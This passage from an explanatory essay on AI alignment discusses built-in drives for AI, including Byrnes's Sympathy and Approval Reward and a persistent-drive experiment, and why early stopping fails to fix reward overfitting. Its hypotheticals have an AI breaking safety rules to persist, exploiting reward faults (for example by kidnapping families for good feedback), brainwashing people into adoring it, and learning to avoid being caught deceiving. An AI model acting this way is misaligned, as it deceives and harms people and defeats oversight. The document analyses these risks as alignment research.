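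The results have other limitations. Copies replaced one another in a population, so the process resembles evolution more than childhood. Shkolnikov acknowledges that he used only three independent runs per condition, one kind of body and one kind of food. He hasn't tested the id and ego together, or an id that works across many kinds of task.

He also hasn't tested the safeguards he proposes, which he calls a persistent alignment boundary. They would include trusted observations, limits on what the system may do, a record of who authorised each action, and hard constraints that the id can't change. They are necessary because an id that keeps adapting might learn to break a safety rule if doing so helped the system persist. He lists nine risks of such systems and counts only two as demonstrated, both in the simulated dish. In this design, the AI's good behaviour depends largely on constraints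 outside the drive that keeps it going.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes focuses on what a built-in drive should aim for. In *Notes on technical alignment* (2026), he imagines that a research group has already built an AI that learns like a brain and is indifferent to human welfare. The group asks him what reward function to give it, and he starts from the social drives that he thinks make most people care about one another.

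Approval Reward uses the same mechanism as Sympathy Reward, in the special case where a friend is thinking about *you*. If she seems impressed, that feels good, and if she seems disgusted, it feels bad. Byrnes thinks this begins with other people's actual reactions and extends to imagined ones, until a person takes pride in being honest or helpful even when nobody is watching. Both drives have a reversed form that applies to enemies:

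| | When the other person feels something | When the other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and respect you |
| Enemy | "Schadenfreude Reward": you want them to suffer | "Provocation Reward": you want to pick a fight |

To build Sympathy Reward, an engineer would need a way to detect people and read their feelings. Detecting people is easier, because ordinary machine learning can already recognise faces and speech, and engineers can freeze those detectors. Reading feelings is harder, because the reward function needs a way to locate an idea such as sadness in the AI's learned model of the world. Turner doubts that a genome can do this, but engineers can examine a network after training and look for the part that represents sadness. They would have to keep checking, because the AI's idea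 of sadness may change.

Even if the drives worked as intended, Byrnes foresees several ways in which they could go wrong. (His worries about an AI that gives everyone heroin, and about whether honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, came up earlier.)

An AI with a built-in drive to care about others might care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria if its sense of who counts is too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if that sense is too broad. Humans haven't settled who counts either. Some people care about flies and others don't, and someone who has always thought of bees as little machines may change her mind after reading a blog post.

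This is a particular danger when a learner's concepts are changing, because the learner may have a motive to draw the boundaries of those concepts where it is convenient. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and the learner can stop the unpleasantness either by helping her or by no longer seeing her as someone who can suffer. Byrnes thinks people constantly make choices about how to see others without realising it, partly based on which option feels better. An AI with Sympathy Reward might do the same whenever it revised its concept of a person, and exclude those whose suffering was hardest to relieve.

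Approval Reward has its own dangers. An AI that simply wanted people to admire it could brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains to make them capable of adoring it even more. Byrnes hopes to avoid this by building on pride in doing something well, which depends less on an audience. He describes two ways people acquire such pride. A girl might become proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older children she admires are interested in them, or because she loves the films so much that they become part of how she sees herself. He thinks the second route is more promising for AI. An AI with an innate dislike of confusion might come to take pride in working out the truth and telling people about it.

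Byrnes also worries that the desire for good outcomes will eventually overwhelm the AI's pride in behaving well. For example, an AI that wanted everyone to feel as much pleasure as possible, but also wanted to respect social norms, might gradually shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted. His optimistic counterargument is that an AI with enough foresight would notice this pattern and disapprove of it. He thinks the risk is real but avoidable.

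### Why copying every human drive would be unwise

The set of human drives that can produce kindness also produces cruelty, revenge and war. Copying the whole set into an AI would therefore be risky, even though it would avoid leaving out something important. Byrnes doesn't want an AI with bloodlust, status-seeking or teenage angst, and he would leave out the two drives that apply to enemies.

In his model, this could be as simple as permanently setting the friend-to-enemy variable at the friendly end. The AI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victim. But he thinks people respond to one another's feelings partly by reusing their own reactions, so an AI incapable of anger might respond badly to angry people. He suggests that designers may have to include emotions like anger at a very low strength, perhaps only during training, or find a substitute for them.

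Status-seeking is harder to remove. Byrnes doesn't believe people have an innate drive for status as such, because the idea is too abstract for a genome to specify. He thinks the desire for status comes mainly from Approval Reward, which is also the source of pride in being honest, so designers can't simply delete one and keep the other. They would have to influence what the AI becomes proud of, which depends on its experience as well as its drives.

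The strength of each drive matters too. Byrnes next plans to compare his theory with personality research, hoping to learn which strengths lead adults to tell the truth and respect other people's wishes. Until someone knows this, an instruction to copy the human drives is incomplete, because it leaves out how strong to make each one.

The table compares the proposals with the five requirements.

| Proposal | Fixed rule | Stable inputs | Attachment to learned concepts | Continued action | Worthwhile target |
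|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's intrinsic cost | Yes | Not if it reads learned features; a frozen copy would be stable but crude | Yes, through the critic | Yes | Barely specified |
| Hinton's maternal instincts | Only if the AI chooses to keep them | Not specified | Not specified | Intended | Care, but perhaps not freedom |
| Shkolnikov's experiment | Yes | Yes, in a simulation | Yes, by selection | Yes, in the evolving populations | No |
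| Byrnes's social rewards | Yes | Yes for detecting people, doubtful for reading feelings | Yes, through learned predictors | Yes, but it is unclear when to update | Possibly, with the right balance |

### Under-updating and over-updating

A reward signal that stays active can keep changing what the AI wants, and designers have to decide how much change to allow. In *under-updating*, reward changes the AI's learned values too little, and they fail in new situations. In *over-updating*, reward changes them too much, and the AI learns to exploit faults in the reward. Byrnes calls these under-sculpting and over-sculpting.

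Over-updating is dangerous because learning makes an AI's desires fit its reward more and more closely, including the reward's faults. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI rewarded for good feedback from people, which might eventually discover that it can get it by kidnapping their families. The designers meant the feedback to show that the AI had been helpful, but the learning process has access only to the feedback.

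The obvious remedy is to stop updating the AI's desires before this happens, while letting it keep learning facts. But its desires would then depend on the concepts it had when the updates stopped, and those concepts will change.

*Notes on technical alignment* restates the problem as "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose some system labels things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest, and the labels are right to begin with. The AI learns gut reactions from them, and these affect what it wants to do. The designers have two options:

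- They can keep updating the reactions from new labels. Eventually something such as a new technology creates situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant, and the AI learns to pursue the label. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.
- They can update for a while and then stop. The AI goes on learning about the world, and its old reactions gradually stop meaning what they used to mean.

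The second option is a gradual ontological crisis. Case C of the worked example, in which the child kept reacting to fake tears, was a mild form of it. Case B depended on the first option and worked only because the signal was accurate. If the signal had responded to frowning, the child would have learned to be bothered by frowns, and a powerful enough learner might have dealt with them by making her friend unable to frown.

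### Why early stopping doesn't solve it

Machine learning has a standard remedy for a problem that looks similar. A network that trains too long on a limited set of examples begins to learn their accidental features and then does worse on new examples. Engineers call this *overfitting*, and one way to prevent it is *early stopping*, which means ending training before the network learns those features. This often works because the real pattern tends to be simpler than the accidental features, so the network learns it first.

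Byrnes doubts that values follow the same order. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Neither is obviously simpler, because both require an idea of what the other person believes. But when the learner gets caught, the other person immediately becomes annoyed, while undetected deception often has no effect that the learner can see. He therefore expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught first. If so, it would learn the wrong lesson from the first update, and stopping training early would preserve that lesson.

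Suppose an AI uses the update rule from the earlier example and gets a reward of 1 whenever a person believes what it says. It has two concepts, "being honest" and "being believed", which both start at a weight of 0, and it corrects half of each error. It alternates between honest and misleading statements, and people believe them all.

| Encounter | Prediction | Reward | Weight on "being honest" afterwards | Weight on "being believed" afterwards |
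|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and believed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Misleading and believed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Honest and believed | 1.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Misleading and believed | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.8125 |

If this continues, the weight on honesty approaches 0 and the weight on being believed approaches 1. There is no good moment to stop, because even at the best one, right after the first encounter, the AI already values being believed as much as being honest. This example assumes the AI learns both lessons at the same speed, which is a more generous assumption than Byrnes would make.

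Other standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, have the same weakness because they also favour simple patterns. Even a perfectly timed stop would leave the AI with good reactions attached to concepts it will later replace.

A more selective approach would block some updates and allow others. On Byrnes's account, the brain does this when it updates its predictor for people only while they are present. In 2025 he thought this partly explained why people don't gradually learn to cheat friends who are out of sight. He has since partly changed his mind, and writes in *Notes on technical alignment* that he had overstated the connection between withholding updates and being kind. By itself, withholding updates leads to phobias and excessive caution. He now thinks that what matters in his story of Omega and the distant aliens is that the reward responds to his belief about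 whether the aliens are happy. On this view, giving the reward a worthwhile target matters more than scheduling updates cleverly.

Designers also have to decide whether to lock in any of an AI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If they lock in none, they can't predict what the AI will want after its understanding of the world has changed radically, but locking some in prevents moral progress and makes the AI brittle when its concepts change.

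Byrnes says he went back and forth for some time, rejecting one approach because it meant endless updating and another because it meant the updating would stop. He eventually decided this was a mistake, because no design can be expected to avoid these dilemmas completely. People face them as their own world changes, and would even if nobody could build advanced AI. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to keep updating values rather than lock them in, since humans already keep updating theirs.

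He has two ideas for reducing the danger. One is to start with an AI that studies the situation and discusses options with people but doesn't carry out plans itself. This would delay some of the most disruptive changes, such as new technologies, until after the AI had begun to work on the problem. It wouldn't delay all of them, because an AI could transform its own concepts just by thinking carefully about philosophy. The other idea is to rely on the AI's foresight to protect the values it considers important, as Hinton does when he predicts that his AI mothers would keep their instinct.

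Byrnes doesn't claim that this plan would succeed, but he says he can't see a better option. The AI might reach the right conclusions about what people should do and still fail to convince them.
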